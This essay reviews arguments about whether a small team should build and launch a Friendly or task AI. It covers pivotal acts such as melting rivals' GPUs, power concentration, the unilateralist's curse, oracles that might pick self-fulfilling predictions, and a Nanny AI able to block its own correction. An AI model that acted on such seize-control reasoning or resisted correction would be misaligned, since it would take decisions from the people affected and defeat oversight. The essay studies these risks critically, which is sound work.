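If success is worth 1, a near miss −10 and any other failure 0, a project's expected value can fall before it rises as the project becomes more skilful. A careless project with a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of a near miss has an expected value of 0. A more skilful project might have a 20% chance of success and a 5% chance of a near miss. It is twenty times as likely to succeed, but its expected value is −0.3. With chances of 80% and 2%, the expected value rises to 0.6. Muehlhauser was asking about this kind of dip, but these numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real designs would pass through one.

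The figure of −10 is controversial partly because people disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering of equal intensity balance out might put the worst near miss at about −1, if it contained as much suffering as success would contain happiness. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering wouldn't accept any finite number.

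The −10 figure also combines very different outcomes. Many people would rather live under Williamson's robots than see humanity die out, so they would value that near miss above 0. If nine near misses in ten are worth 0.2 and the tenth is worth −100, the average is about −9.8. If only one in a hundred is that bad, the average is about −0.8. The figure therefore depends mostly on a guess about how often the worst cases occur.

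Even the 0 for extinction is open to dispute, because it leaves out the loss to the people who die and assumes that an unfriendly AI would create no suffering of its own. Tomasik doubted that assumption, because an AI that cared nothing for people might still run large numbers of programs that could suffer. If extinction by such an AI were worth −2, success would be 3 better and a near miss 8 worse. Work that prevented extinction would then be worthwhile if near misses made up less than 27% of the outcomes it produced instead, compared with 9% when extinction is worth 0.

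The possibility of near misses should make competing projects more cautious, because in the 2013 race model a worse catastrophe has the same effect as lower enmity. If 5% of failures were near misses worth −10, the average failure would be worth −0.5 instead of 0, and an enmity of 0.6 would have the same effect as one of 0.4. But this works only if the teams believe near misses are possible, and a team confident enough to launch a superintelligence may also be confident that it has avoided them.

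## Whether a small group could justify launching

A team that finished an AI it believed to be Friendly would still have to decide whether to switch it on. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky argued that switching it on would be extraordinarily dangerous however careful the team had been. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces his argument. He supposed that the Singularity Institute had built an AI far more intelligent than any human, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI's goal was Friendly. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as if the AI were unfriendly.

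He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure, but he listed several ways a mistake could survive the checking. The programmers might translate their values into mathematics wrongly. They might translate them correctly and then find that the values themselves led to disaster. Or the goal might be fine but the AI's model of the world might be wrong, in a way nobody would notice until the AI had already changed a great deal. He thought complicated plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them, and launching would mean "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without any experiments.

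Muehlhauser replied that Friendliness was hard and that even the most dedicated team might get it wrong, but that not trying was worse because it would make an unfriendly AI almost certain. His reply works against giving up on safety, but Karnofsky was proposing a different kind of AI, which he called a tool. It would work out a plan, display it and answer questions about the plan's effects, but would have no means of carrying it out. People would inspect the plan, adjust the program if the plan looked destructive, and carry out good plans by other means. They would automate more of the process only after seeing the program produce safe plans reliably.

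Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that people often couldn't judge such plans. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could tell unaided whether the protein would fold as predicted. People could make the protein and test it, which is the kind of feedback Karnofsky wanted, but they couldn't test a plan for the whole world that way. Even accurate predictions could do harm. In an example from one of Yudkowsky's readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

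In response to the 90% figure, Yudkowsky said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. Proving that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself would show only that it might work, and he thought most goals that looked good at first would still lead it to kill everyone. He said the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove, but he thought this difficulty was finite, because people want only so many things and a human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that the reviewers would miss something.

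That is a fair question, and Karnofsky's only answer was general experience with complicated plans. But a finite problem can be too large for the people working on it. One reader pointed out that attackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining together 14 separate bugs, and Chrome doesn't rewrite itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, but a team in a race has neither advantage. Doubts about Karnofsky's figure don't justify a launch, because a team that can't tell whether its chance of disaster is 10% or 90% should wait if it can do so safely.

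### Putting unsettled philosophy to use

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argued that the institute's plan was bad even if alignment turned out to be technically easy. One of his reasons was that the institute meant to build a superintelligence based on its own new or controversial philosophy. He developed this objection in *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), whose title adapts cryptographers' warning against using ciphers of one's own invention. He was happy for people to think up new theories, but objected to building highly consequential systems that depended on them before other people had reviewed them at length and largely agreed.

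Metaethics affects which designs are safe. Wei Dai argued that if there are objective moral truths, an AI should find and follow them, and human values would be the wrong target for alignment. If there are no such truths, an AI sent to look for them could be disastrous. Some philosophers think moral claims don't state facts, so nobody can be wrong about their values. Designers who assumed this would see no need for an AI to help people notice their moral errors, and leaving out that help would be a serious omission if people do make such errors.

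Philosophers also lack a decisive way to show that a theory is wrong. They can show that it implies something strange, but a determined supporter can accept the implication and keep the theory.

Wei Dai had pressed MIRI on this in 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. He wrote that a Friendly AI's philosophical assumptions might govern the world permanently, yet philosophers had fully solved almost none of the important problems in their field. A reader objected that philosophical problems are reclassified as science once they are solved. Wei Dai replied that people could check the solutions to most of those problems by proof or experiment, which didn't seem to be true of the problems involved in Friendly AI.

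Yudkowsky expected the right answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. He thought other philosophers worked so differently from him that their failures were little evidence of his own chances. Wei Dai replied that short answers can be hard to find. Computer scientists, for example, had spent decades on whether P equals NP, which is a yes-or-no question. He feared that Yudkowsky would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail to solve the problems and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, but Wei Dai had found that solution thoroughly unsatisfying.

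The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also took part in the 2013 exchange, doubted that anyone had to settle these questions first. He thought people could build machines that pursued whatever people would choose after thinking for longer, or that left people in control to make further choices. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* presents a similar argument, that an aligned AI at least as good at metaethics as its makers could do the remaining thinking for them. Wei Dai answered that defining "thinking for longer" or "remaining in control" was a hard philosophical problem.

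Putting the philosophy off is a good answer when people can still correct the result. It is weaker for a sovereign AI, which acts on its own judgement across the whole world, because its makers may get no second chance to say what they meant. Wei Dai suggested that designers look for schemes that would turn out well under every plausible position people hold and, if they couldn't find any, tell their bosses, the government and the public.

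### Problems that nobody in charge can see

A team might also overlook a danger. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), also by Wei Dai, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to launch an AI while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well launch anyway.

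From this Wei Dai concluded that solving legible problems can do harm. Suppose a design has ten dangerous faults and the people in charge understand seven of them. Once researchers fix those seven, the launch goes ahead with three faults left. If researchers instead explain one of the other three to the people in charge, they have to delay the launch. He therefore thought that making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it. His examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include AI that makes catastrophic philosophical errors and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good.

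Readers doubted that leaders would stop even for a problem they understood. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suspected that some neglected problems were neglected for good reason, and worried that Wei Dai would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Christiano had earlier argued that researchers may have to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve the obscure ones.

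These objections matter less for a team like the one MIRI had in mind. Its members would be safety researchers who intended to stop if they saw any problem, so the danger was that they would all miss one.

### Power and permission

Wei Dai's remaining two objections would apply even to a flawless design. If the plan worked, a small group would at some point hold the power to alter or destroy the world. A team using coherent extrapolated volition would intend to leave the big decisions to humanity, but someone would still have to set the AI's goal, and until the launch, the people with access to the AI could give it a different one.

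Most people, if they knew about the plan, also wouldn't have trusted MIRI or any similar group to carry it out. Wei Dai concluded that MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules. MIRI could have answered that its AI would take everyone's wishes into account, but the AI would do so only after the launch. By then, MIRI would already have exposed everyone to the risk of a faulty launch without asking them.

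Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that these were terrible features of the world's situation that nobody had much hope of avoiding. He described his comment as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. He expected a joint government project to build superintelligence, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, to rely on unsettled philosophy too, ignore illegible problems, and leave a few key people able to seize power. He thought such a project would be ethically better as a procedure but would probably turn out much worse than MIRI building the AI in 2010.

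He may be right that every project would have these problems, but they would be less severe in some. In a project with several governments, outside inspectors and a large staff, more people would have to cooperate in a seizure of power, and any of them could expose it. Such a project would also have some claim to act for the people it put at risk.

### Pointless or reckless

Wei Dai argued that, because of uncertainty about hidden problems, a small team could never become justifiably confident enough to launch, even if its design was in fact safe. A cautious team would therefore never launch, making the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

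Carl Shulman, who had worked on strategy with Yudkowsky, had given the best reply years earlier. In a passage that Wei Dai quoted in 2013, Shulman wrote that a main purpose of having a small team was that it could "actually stop and abandon" a design it couldn't show to be safe. Yudkowsky's phrase for this was "halt, melt, and catch fire". On this view, caution makes the plan worth trying, because the team either finds a safe design or does no harm.

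Whether this works depends on how reliably the team spots a bad design. Suppose that one design in ten is safe, and that the team always recognises a safe one:

| Share of unsafe designs the team catches | Chance that a given design passes | Chance that a design which passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 80% | 28% | 36% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 92% |

Even if a team catches four in five unsafe designs, nearly two-thirds of the designs it approves are unsafe. Starting again after each rejection doesn't help, because a design will eventually pass, and it will still have only a 36% chance of being safe. The team would have to be willing to abandon the whole project, not just individual designs.

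MIRI gave up on its main research programme in 2020 and later turned to campaigning for a halt. Habryka thought this bore out Shulman's prediction quite well. It is evidence that the people involved could abandon years of their own work, which many organisations can't do. But MIRI stopped because it had no design that worked. Stopping would have been much harder with a finished AI that looked safe and a rival close behind. Wei Dai thought everyone had been lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were so far from working. He wrote that if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

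A cautious team might never launch anything and still produce results that a larger and more open project could check and use, so the charge that such a team is pointless goes a little too far. Some of those results would be dual-use, however.

Whether a launch is reckless also depends on what would happen without it. If a team's design has a 60% chance of being safe and somebody else is about to launch one with a 10% chance, launching first gives humanity much better odds. If waiting would leave a 70% chance of a good outcome, the same launch makes things worse. One of Wei Dai's readers had always taken the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, and said it was no use listing its faults without comparing it with an alternative.

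A small group would be right to compare its own chance of success with everyone else's, but its members would have to estimate both after years of working towards a launch. Yudkowsky also warned against this sort of reasoning in 2008, writing that being better than one's rivals doesn't make a machine safe.

### From sovereign AI to task AI

The plan Wei Dai opposed was to build a sovereign AI. MIRI's leaders later came to prefer a task AI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to finish with a bounded amount of effort. If asked to paint one car pink, it should paint the car and stop, without filling the universe with pink cars or using up the planet to make certain that the paint is dry.

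A task AI might be easier to make safe, though Arbital describes the change as one from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The AI can ask its operators what they mean, before and during a job. They have to explain only what counts as doing that job safely, which is hard for "cure cancer" but probably easier than explaining everything people value. The AI also needs only as much power as the job requires. Yudkowsky explained in *Limited AGI* that designers could then avoid running a dangerous search for solutions, instead of having to ensure that it returned a safe one. He added that such limits are harder to impose than they look, since more power helps with almost any task and narrow abilities often follow from general ones.

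The dates are a little uncertain. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2025 post remembered a deliberate switch around 2016 but wasn't sure of the year. Wei Dai, relying on an AI-compiled timeline, thought Yudkowsky had probably changed his mind in 2014 or 2015. Yudkowsky last updated *Limited AGI* in February 2017. In his list of requirements for an AGI project, written that November, he already assumed that the project would use a limited AI to stop others from building a dangerous one.

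A task AI avoids part of Wei Dai's criticism, because its makers don't have to settle the nature of morality before they switch it on. Dai agreed that he would press that point less, but he thought such an AI would still depend on unsettled questions about how an agent should choose. Hidden faults also have less opportunity to do damage, because a task AI has less power and does shorter jobs.

Building a task AI instead of a sovereign AI makes the problem of power worse. Arbital admits that a sovereign AI tempts its makers to abuse its power chiefly while they are building it, whereas a task AI tempts its operators for as long as they use it. Operators who planned to give up their power after one job would have to hold to that plan the whole time. An AI that can shut down every rival laboratory can presumably also shut down a newspaper or a parliament, and it won't refuse an order just because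 it is immoral.

In the discussion under the Arbital article, Christiano argued that people will soon become a bottleneck if they have to supply every decision about what the AI does next, especially when those decisions require help from other AIs. He preferred an AI that usually predicted what its operators would say and checked with them only occasionally. Yudkowsky thought predicting people that well was much harder than making an AI that could produce a burrito without side effects. A slow, heavily supervised AI would need a long lead over its rivals, and Jessica Taylor recalled that MIRI expected such a lead.

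### Whether any task would be enough

The job had to be a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since about 2021, researchers have used the term for something that wins outright or makes winning drastically more likely. The definition is deliberately strict so that people don't call any useful work pivotal because it might help indirectly.

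Arbital illustrates what counts as pivotal with a pack of cards in which a red ace is a Friendly superintelligence and a black ace an unfriendly one. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears. Slowing the deal by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would be very welcome. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though it wouldn't end the game. Making a billion dollars, curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal.

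The article's main example is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. They could do a century of research in less than four days. This wouldn't make the world safe by itself, because the copies might fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than everyone else in the race.

People at MIRI also discussed melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, her colleagues told her the act had to be much bigger. Wei Dai thought melting the chips wouldn't work either, since people would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. He said Yudkowsky really had a different task in mind, which Yudkowsky had kept secret, but he thought that one had similar problems.

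Task AI in general faces a serious difficulty, because its safety comes partly from having a job that ends, while the danger from other projects continues. Destroying their chips once would delay them by a few years at most. If the AI keeps watch and destroys new chips indefinitely, it governs the world in at least one respect, and much of the benefit of a limited task is lost.

Copying researchers avoids this by using the time to prepare something better. As one of Wei Dai's readers described the plan, the task AI would stabilise the world, a team probably made up of uploaded researchers would solve the full problem of Friendliness, and the team would then launch a sovereign AI. But this brings back the launch that Wei Dai objected to. Although the researchers would have had far longer to check their work, and perhaps to settle some of the philosophy, they would still be a very small group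 with an enormous advantage over everyone else, deciding for people who hadn't chosen them.

### The case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thought that even intending to carry out a pivotal act was harmful. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he asked people who believed humanity was on a dangerous path to consider ways that many people and institutions could together change its course through separate acts. He conceded that involving more of them makes coordination harder, but thought this approach might still be more practical than a single act by one group and would involve less extreme risks.

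A plan to stop everyone else's AI by force gives the others a reason to launch first. The post *Claim* examines this with a game between two equally capable developers. Suppose one is already racing, and each launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at −1. For the second developer, staying out is worth 0.2 (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2). If the winner will stop all other AI projects, there will be only one launch whether or not the second developer joins. Joining gives it an even chance of winning and raises its expected value to 0.4 (0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2).

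If neither developer can stop the other, both launch, and the world has a 64% chance of surviving both launches. Joining the race is then worth only 0.12 to the second developer (0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36), so it does better to stay out. In this example, a credible plan for a pivotal act removes the real danger of a second launch, but that danger was also the main reason not to race, so the plan encourages more people to try to launch first.

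People also disagree about how useful the concept is. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. One reply proposed dropping the term because it encourages people to think up heroic actions, and heroic changes usually aren't what makes a complex system safer. Habryka still finds it useful. He counts an international ban on AI as a pivotal act, and by that definition MIRI is still working towards one. A ban that governments negotiate and enforce is also fairly close to what Critch was recommending, so the dispute is partly about who acts and whether others have agreed to it.

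### The unilateralist's curse

If several teams can each launch without the others' consent, the world depends on the judgement of the most optimistic team. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Even if all the teams want the same thing and study the question carefully and honestly, the launch goes ahead if just one of them makes a large enough mistake.

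Suppose an AI design is unsafe, and ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group launches is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With thirty groups, it is about 79%. To keep the total risk for ten groups at 5%, each would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

The curse also affects how much a group should trust its own estimate. If ten groups estimate the value of a launch and their errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A group that is more eager to launch than all the others should therefore suspect that it has made the largest mistake. The absence of other launches is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the other groups may have nothing to launch.

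One remedy is to require a second group's agreement. In the example with ten groups, the chance that at least two wrongly approve is about 9%, compared with 40% for at least one. The requirement helps much less if the groups share the same blind spots. If all ten would make exactly the same mistake, the risk is 5% with or without a second opinion.

Requiring everyone's agreement errs in the opposite direction, toward too much caution. If a design is safe, but each of ten groups independently has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, all ten will approve it only 3% of the time. That may be acceptable when a mistaken launch, unlike a mistaken delay, would be permanent, but it makes the harm caused by waiting more important.

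In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one alignment researcher said that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Wei Dai said he would have been more inclined to excuse MIRI if, while pursuing its plan, it had also said that nobody should build AGI, but he couldn't recall it doing so until its latest change of strategy. He wouldn't endorse the researcher's rule, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. If ten groups sincerely adopted the rule, each would see the other nine as its reason to launch.

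### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". No small group could meet these conditions by itself. Wei Dai said the reasoning behind the statement was the same as his own argument about trust.

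Requiring consensus protects against the unilateralist's curse because a single optimistic group can't reach it alone. Consensus also needs a good deal of openness, since scientists can't agree that a design is safe if they haven't seen it. Yudkowsky's plan for a tightly closed project could hardly have met this condition. Wei Dai wanted thousands of world-class researchers to examine a design over years or decades.

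Even this standard wouldn't have satisfied Karnofsky in 2012. He imagined a hundred reviewers agreeing that the AI was safe, and still expected disaster because nobody had tested the theory by experiment. A consensus among scientists is worth much more when it rests on long experience with similar but weaker systems than when it rests on reading a proof. But that experience wouldn't test the step from those systems to one that nobody could switch off.

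Public support addresses a different objection. Voters can decide how much risk to their own lives to accept, if any, even though they can't tell whether a proof is correct. The two short conditions leave open how large a majority would be enough, and whether support in a few rich countries could count for the whole world. The ban might also fail to cover a task AI. An AI that was superhuman only at a few kinds of engineering wouldn't be a superintelligence in the usual sense, but it might be able to carry out a pivotal act, and the objections about power and consent would apply just as strongly.

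The researcher who was willing to build an aligned AGI first had signed the Statement. He told Wei Dai that he took governance, public distrust and extreme concentrations of power very seriously, but that depending on the situation he might still tell a team with a safe task AI to go ahead. Wei Dai was surprised that a signatory would say this. The two positions are consistent only if the Statement describes how the world should behave and the exception applies when the world has ignored it. Any group that wants to launch can claim that the world has ignored the Statement, and the claim will be true unless someone can make the other groups wait.

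## The alternatives of delay, prohibition and enhanced human intelligence

As Steven Byrnes replied in a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the faults of the old plan to build Friendly AI first don't refute it if every other plan is worse, so its critics need an alternative. If their alternative is that nobody builds a superintelligence, the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can prevent one from being built.

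The plan's defenders can't know that every alternative is worse unless they have examined the others just as carefully. The institute's early papers gave most of the alternatives a few pages at best.

Critics may also agree that a plan is bad without agreeing on a better one, so their disagreement over alternatives doesn't vindicate the plan. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* gives an example with three critics, each able to narrow 10,000 strategies down to ten. If their lists share only the best strategy, they contain 28 strategies in total, and a plan on none of them is very probably poor. Yet if each critic picks a favourite at random from their own list, all three will pick the best strategy only once in a thousand times.

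Wei Dai did have an alternative. In 2011 he had proposed delaying AI while people raised human intelligence.

### Raising human intelligence first

Intelligence amplification means making people more intelligent by biological or technical methods. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity listed it as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. Wei Dai argued in 2011 that people may be intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence but not a Friendly one. Humans seem barely capable of building an unfriendly one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required the same minimum level of intelligence. If building a Friendly one requires more, a project staffed by today's researchers will probably fail however much money it has, and it may build an unfriendly AI by accident.

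He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and delaying AI until they grew up. One reader pointed out that cloning people by the method used for Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages and early deaths for each success. Embryo selection looked more practical. In 2009, Carl Shulman had discussed a faster version, in which scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the selected embryos and combine them to make the next generation, without waiting for any children to grow up.

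Even a modest rise in average intelligence could produce many exceptional people. If IQ scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 21 million scores above 180. Raising the mean by ten points raises this to about one in 650,000, roughly 32 times as many people. Real scores don't follow the curve closely so far from the mean, and a high IQ doesn't guarantee the talent Friendly AI would require, but a higher mean would clearly increase the number of people with very high scores.

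Wei Dai's argument gives a good reason to think that building Friendly AI takes more ability than building unfriendly AI. It doesn't show how much more, or that today's researchers lack that ability. He also expected people of middling ability to be the most likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident, since the least able can't build any AI and the most able would avoid the mistake. A small enhancement could therefore increase the danger by moving more people into that middle range.

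### Yudkowsky's and Muehlhauser's doubts

Yudkowsky had argued tentatively against relying on enhancement in a draft of his 2008 chapter. He began with the extreme case of scanning a person's brain neuron by neuron, running the copy on a computer and then upgrading it. The computer would need far more computing power than the brain, because it would have to imitate the brain's biology as well as its thinking. The scans would show researchers how the brain's circuits worked, and they would have to understand those circuits in detail to upgrade them. People with that much computing power and knowledge would find it easier to build an AI. He compared building an AI to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, which is hard but still easier than enlarging a living bird to that size.

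He had other worries about changing living people. The brain didn't evolve to be upgraded, so a large change might drive a person insane, and an insane person of superhuman ability could build a dangerous AI. Regulators might forbid the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their field. Smaller improvements seemed safer but less useful. Unless enhancement produced somebody more able than any existing person, it might be better to use the same effort to persuade a brilliant living scientist to work on the problem.

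Yudkowsky's main argument was that work on Friendly AI does no harm if enhancement comes first, whereas people who wait for enhanced successors will have nothing ready if AI comes first. He added that he wasn't confident Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might change jobs if somebody found a good method of enhancement. The published chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) keeps only a paragraph of this discussion. In it, he grants that successful enhancement would make Friendly AI easier, but doubts that people could make enhancement come first if AI was naturally much easier to achieve.

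This comparison assumes that work on Friendly AI is harmless, which isn't true of dual-use research. It also leaves out the delay Wei Dai wanted, since he did not propose that careful people wait while everyone else kept building AI. But Yudkowsky's worry about time was reasonable. A child born in 2008, when his chapter appeared, only turned 18 in 2026, and scientists in 2008 knew almost none of the genetic variants they would have had to select for.

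Muehlhauser returned to the question in 2013, in what he called a quick sketch. He guessed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and weren't racing anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he wasn't convinced that either improves much with IQ above about 140. He thought the most important consideration was that enhancement would spread widely and speed up the whole economy. Like Yudkowsky, he leaned at the time towards thinking that slower growth gave Friendly AI better odds.

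He also considered letting only Friendly AI researchers use the technology, but thought this would be very hard to arrange. It might work if the method had a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of causing cancer, because then only the most dedicated people would accept it.

One reader objected that Muehlhauser had asked only whether people of ordinary genius could solve the problem. A team can also wrongly believe it has solved the problem, and the reader expected more intelligent people to make this mistake less often. This matters because a modest improvement in detecting errors can greatly raise the chance that an approved design is safe, as in the earlier example of a team screening its designs.

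### Whether more geniuses would help

Byrnes pointed out that most of today's geniuses don't work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance unfriendly AI. His starting assumption was that a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on everything and reach the same bad outcome sooner. In the timing model, speeding up all the work equally leaves the odds unchanged.

The odds do change if the newcomers divide themselves between safety and capability differently from existing researchers. Imagine that 1,000 people work on making AI safe and 99,000 on making it more capable, and that 1,000 equally productive people join them. If ten of the newcomers choose safety, both fields grow by 1%. If a hundred do, safety research grows by 10% and capability research by only 0.9%. Enhancement could therefore improve the odds even if most enhanced people worked on capability,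 as long as they chose safety more often than present researchers do.

Byrnes doubted that they would, because as far as he could see, intelligence had little to do with whether people understood the danger and acted sensibly on it. He didn't expect enhancement to improve political or business leadership either, because the most intelligent people aren't the ones in charge now, and a few thousand more of them wouldn't change that. The science for selecting children's personalities doesn't exist yet, and if it were developed, he saw no reason to think parents would use it mainly to have children who helped with AI risk.

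*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), by a researcher who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), answers this kind of objection. It mainly argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People trying to build any powerful AI can proceed by trial and error until a machine works well enough to kill everyone. A Friendly superintelligence has to work the first time, so its builders depend more on theory, and extra intelligence should therefore help them more.

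tsvibt also expects enhanced people to change what other researchers can defend. At present an AI developer can dismiss critics on the grounds that they don't understand the technology. This would be much harder if a large number of people were plainly more able and better informed, and nearly all of them said to stop. An enhanced population might also cure diseases and produce other benefits that people now hope to get from AI, which would weaken the case for taking the risk.

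The essay also makes a shorter, less convincing argument. It applies a "reversal test", which asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. tsvibt thinks it wouldn't, and adds that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. But lower intelligence might reduce the danger from AI, because people who weren't intelligent enough to make advanced computer chips would have nothing to fear from superintelligence.

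The strongest objection is that enhancement takes too long. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* noted that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The post had argued that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would be valuable if AI was 40 or 50 years away. That value depends heavily on how far away AI is. Suppose developing the technology takes ten years and the children need another 25. If each year brings a 2% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance that nobody does so in those 35 years is 49%. With a 10% chance each year, it is 2.5%. Saving ten years raises these figures to 60% and 7%.

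In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader thought human enhancement would clearly take much longer to arrive than superintelligence. The reply was that there might well be enough time, and that brain implants or drugs acting on the brain's signalling molecules could in theory work much faster because they would enhance adults. No such method has yet produced a large gain in general intelligence.

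Enhancement also had few people working on it. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that when they suggested it needed talent and money, others replied that surely MIRI was already doing it. Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's confidence in building Friendly AI directly had drawn people away from enhancement, though he said he had no direct evidence. Another participant blamed its association with eugenics, which makes most people uneasy.

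### Tools, oracles and the AI Nanny

Other critics of the plan wanted to build a more limited kind of AI, such as Karnofsky's tool AI, but people often couldn't check the plans it would produce.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, perhaps from a sealed computer. Unlike a tool, it might be an agent with a goal of its own, such as giving accurate answers. Its answers would still affect the world. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail and many people trust it, they will withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. An oracle whose only goal was accuracy would have a reason to choose self-fulfilling predictions. Whoever controlled an oracle could also ask it how to build an AI without its limits.

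Yudkowsky had a more general objection to limited systems. In his printed chapter, he considered AIs that choose not to increase their abilities beyond a fixed point. He argued that if these "capped" AIs can't defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them, they make no difference to the final outcome, because somebody will eventually build an uncapped AI, which may be unfriendly.

The argument is slightly overstated, because a safe tool could help researchers solve the larger problem before then. But a developer's decision to build only tools doesn't bind its rivals, and customers will often pay more for a system that does the work than for one that only describes it. Companies first sold language models mainly as programs that answered questions. Within a few years they were connecting the models to other software and letting them carry out long tasks as agents.

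In the early 2010s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would be somewhat more intelligent than people, but not vastly so. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until they understood superintelligence better. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or rapidly becoming more intelligent, and it would have to hand over power within 200 years.

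The main difficulty with a Nanny AI is that its builders would already have to solve much of the problem of Friendly AI. The Nanny would need to understand what protecting people means, keep its goals for two centuries and give up power at the end. If its builders got any of this wrong, it could use its control of the world's cameras and robots to stop anyone from correcting it. Even if the AI worked as intended, whoever set its instructions would still have decided how everyone else lived.

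### Why the institute ruled out a treaty

The institute's 2010 paper has only one sentence on a restrictive global treaty, which Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote would be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it offered. For that reason, they gave Friendly AI as the institute's main approach. Yudkowsky had made a longer case against a ban in 2001.

In his 2008 chapter, he was more careful about what he called impossible. Speeding up a good technology needs only a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one needs a majoritarian strategy, which he considered difficult. Only a complete halt tends to need unanimity. He advised people to estimate how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, and then ask which should come first.

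By his own account, slowing AI down was difficult, but building a Friendly AI was an extremely difficult technical challenge. Yet the institute put years of effort into building a Friendly AI and very little into slowing AI down.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused people worried about AI of a double standard. In her telling, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then given up. When others suggested trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they called coordinating so many people unrealistic. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI would work, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

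One argument she answered was that valuable technologies always get built. She listed several that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures all avoid cloning people, without any explicit agreement to do so. A valuable technology can also be delayed when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

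These examples are good evidence that people can slow a technology down, but much weaker evidence that they can stop one for good. If the third premise is right, a country without superintelligence might be at the mercy of a country that has it, which isn't true of a strep A vaccine. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Treaties have kept the number of nuclear states far below what many people once feared, but they haven't prevented new ones.

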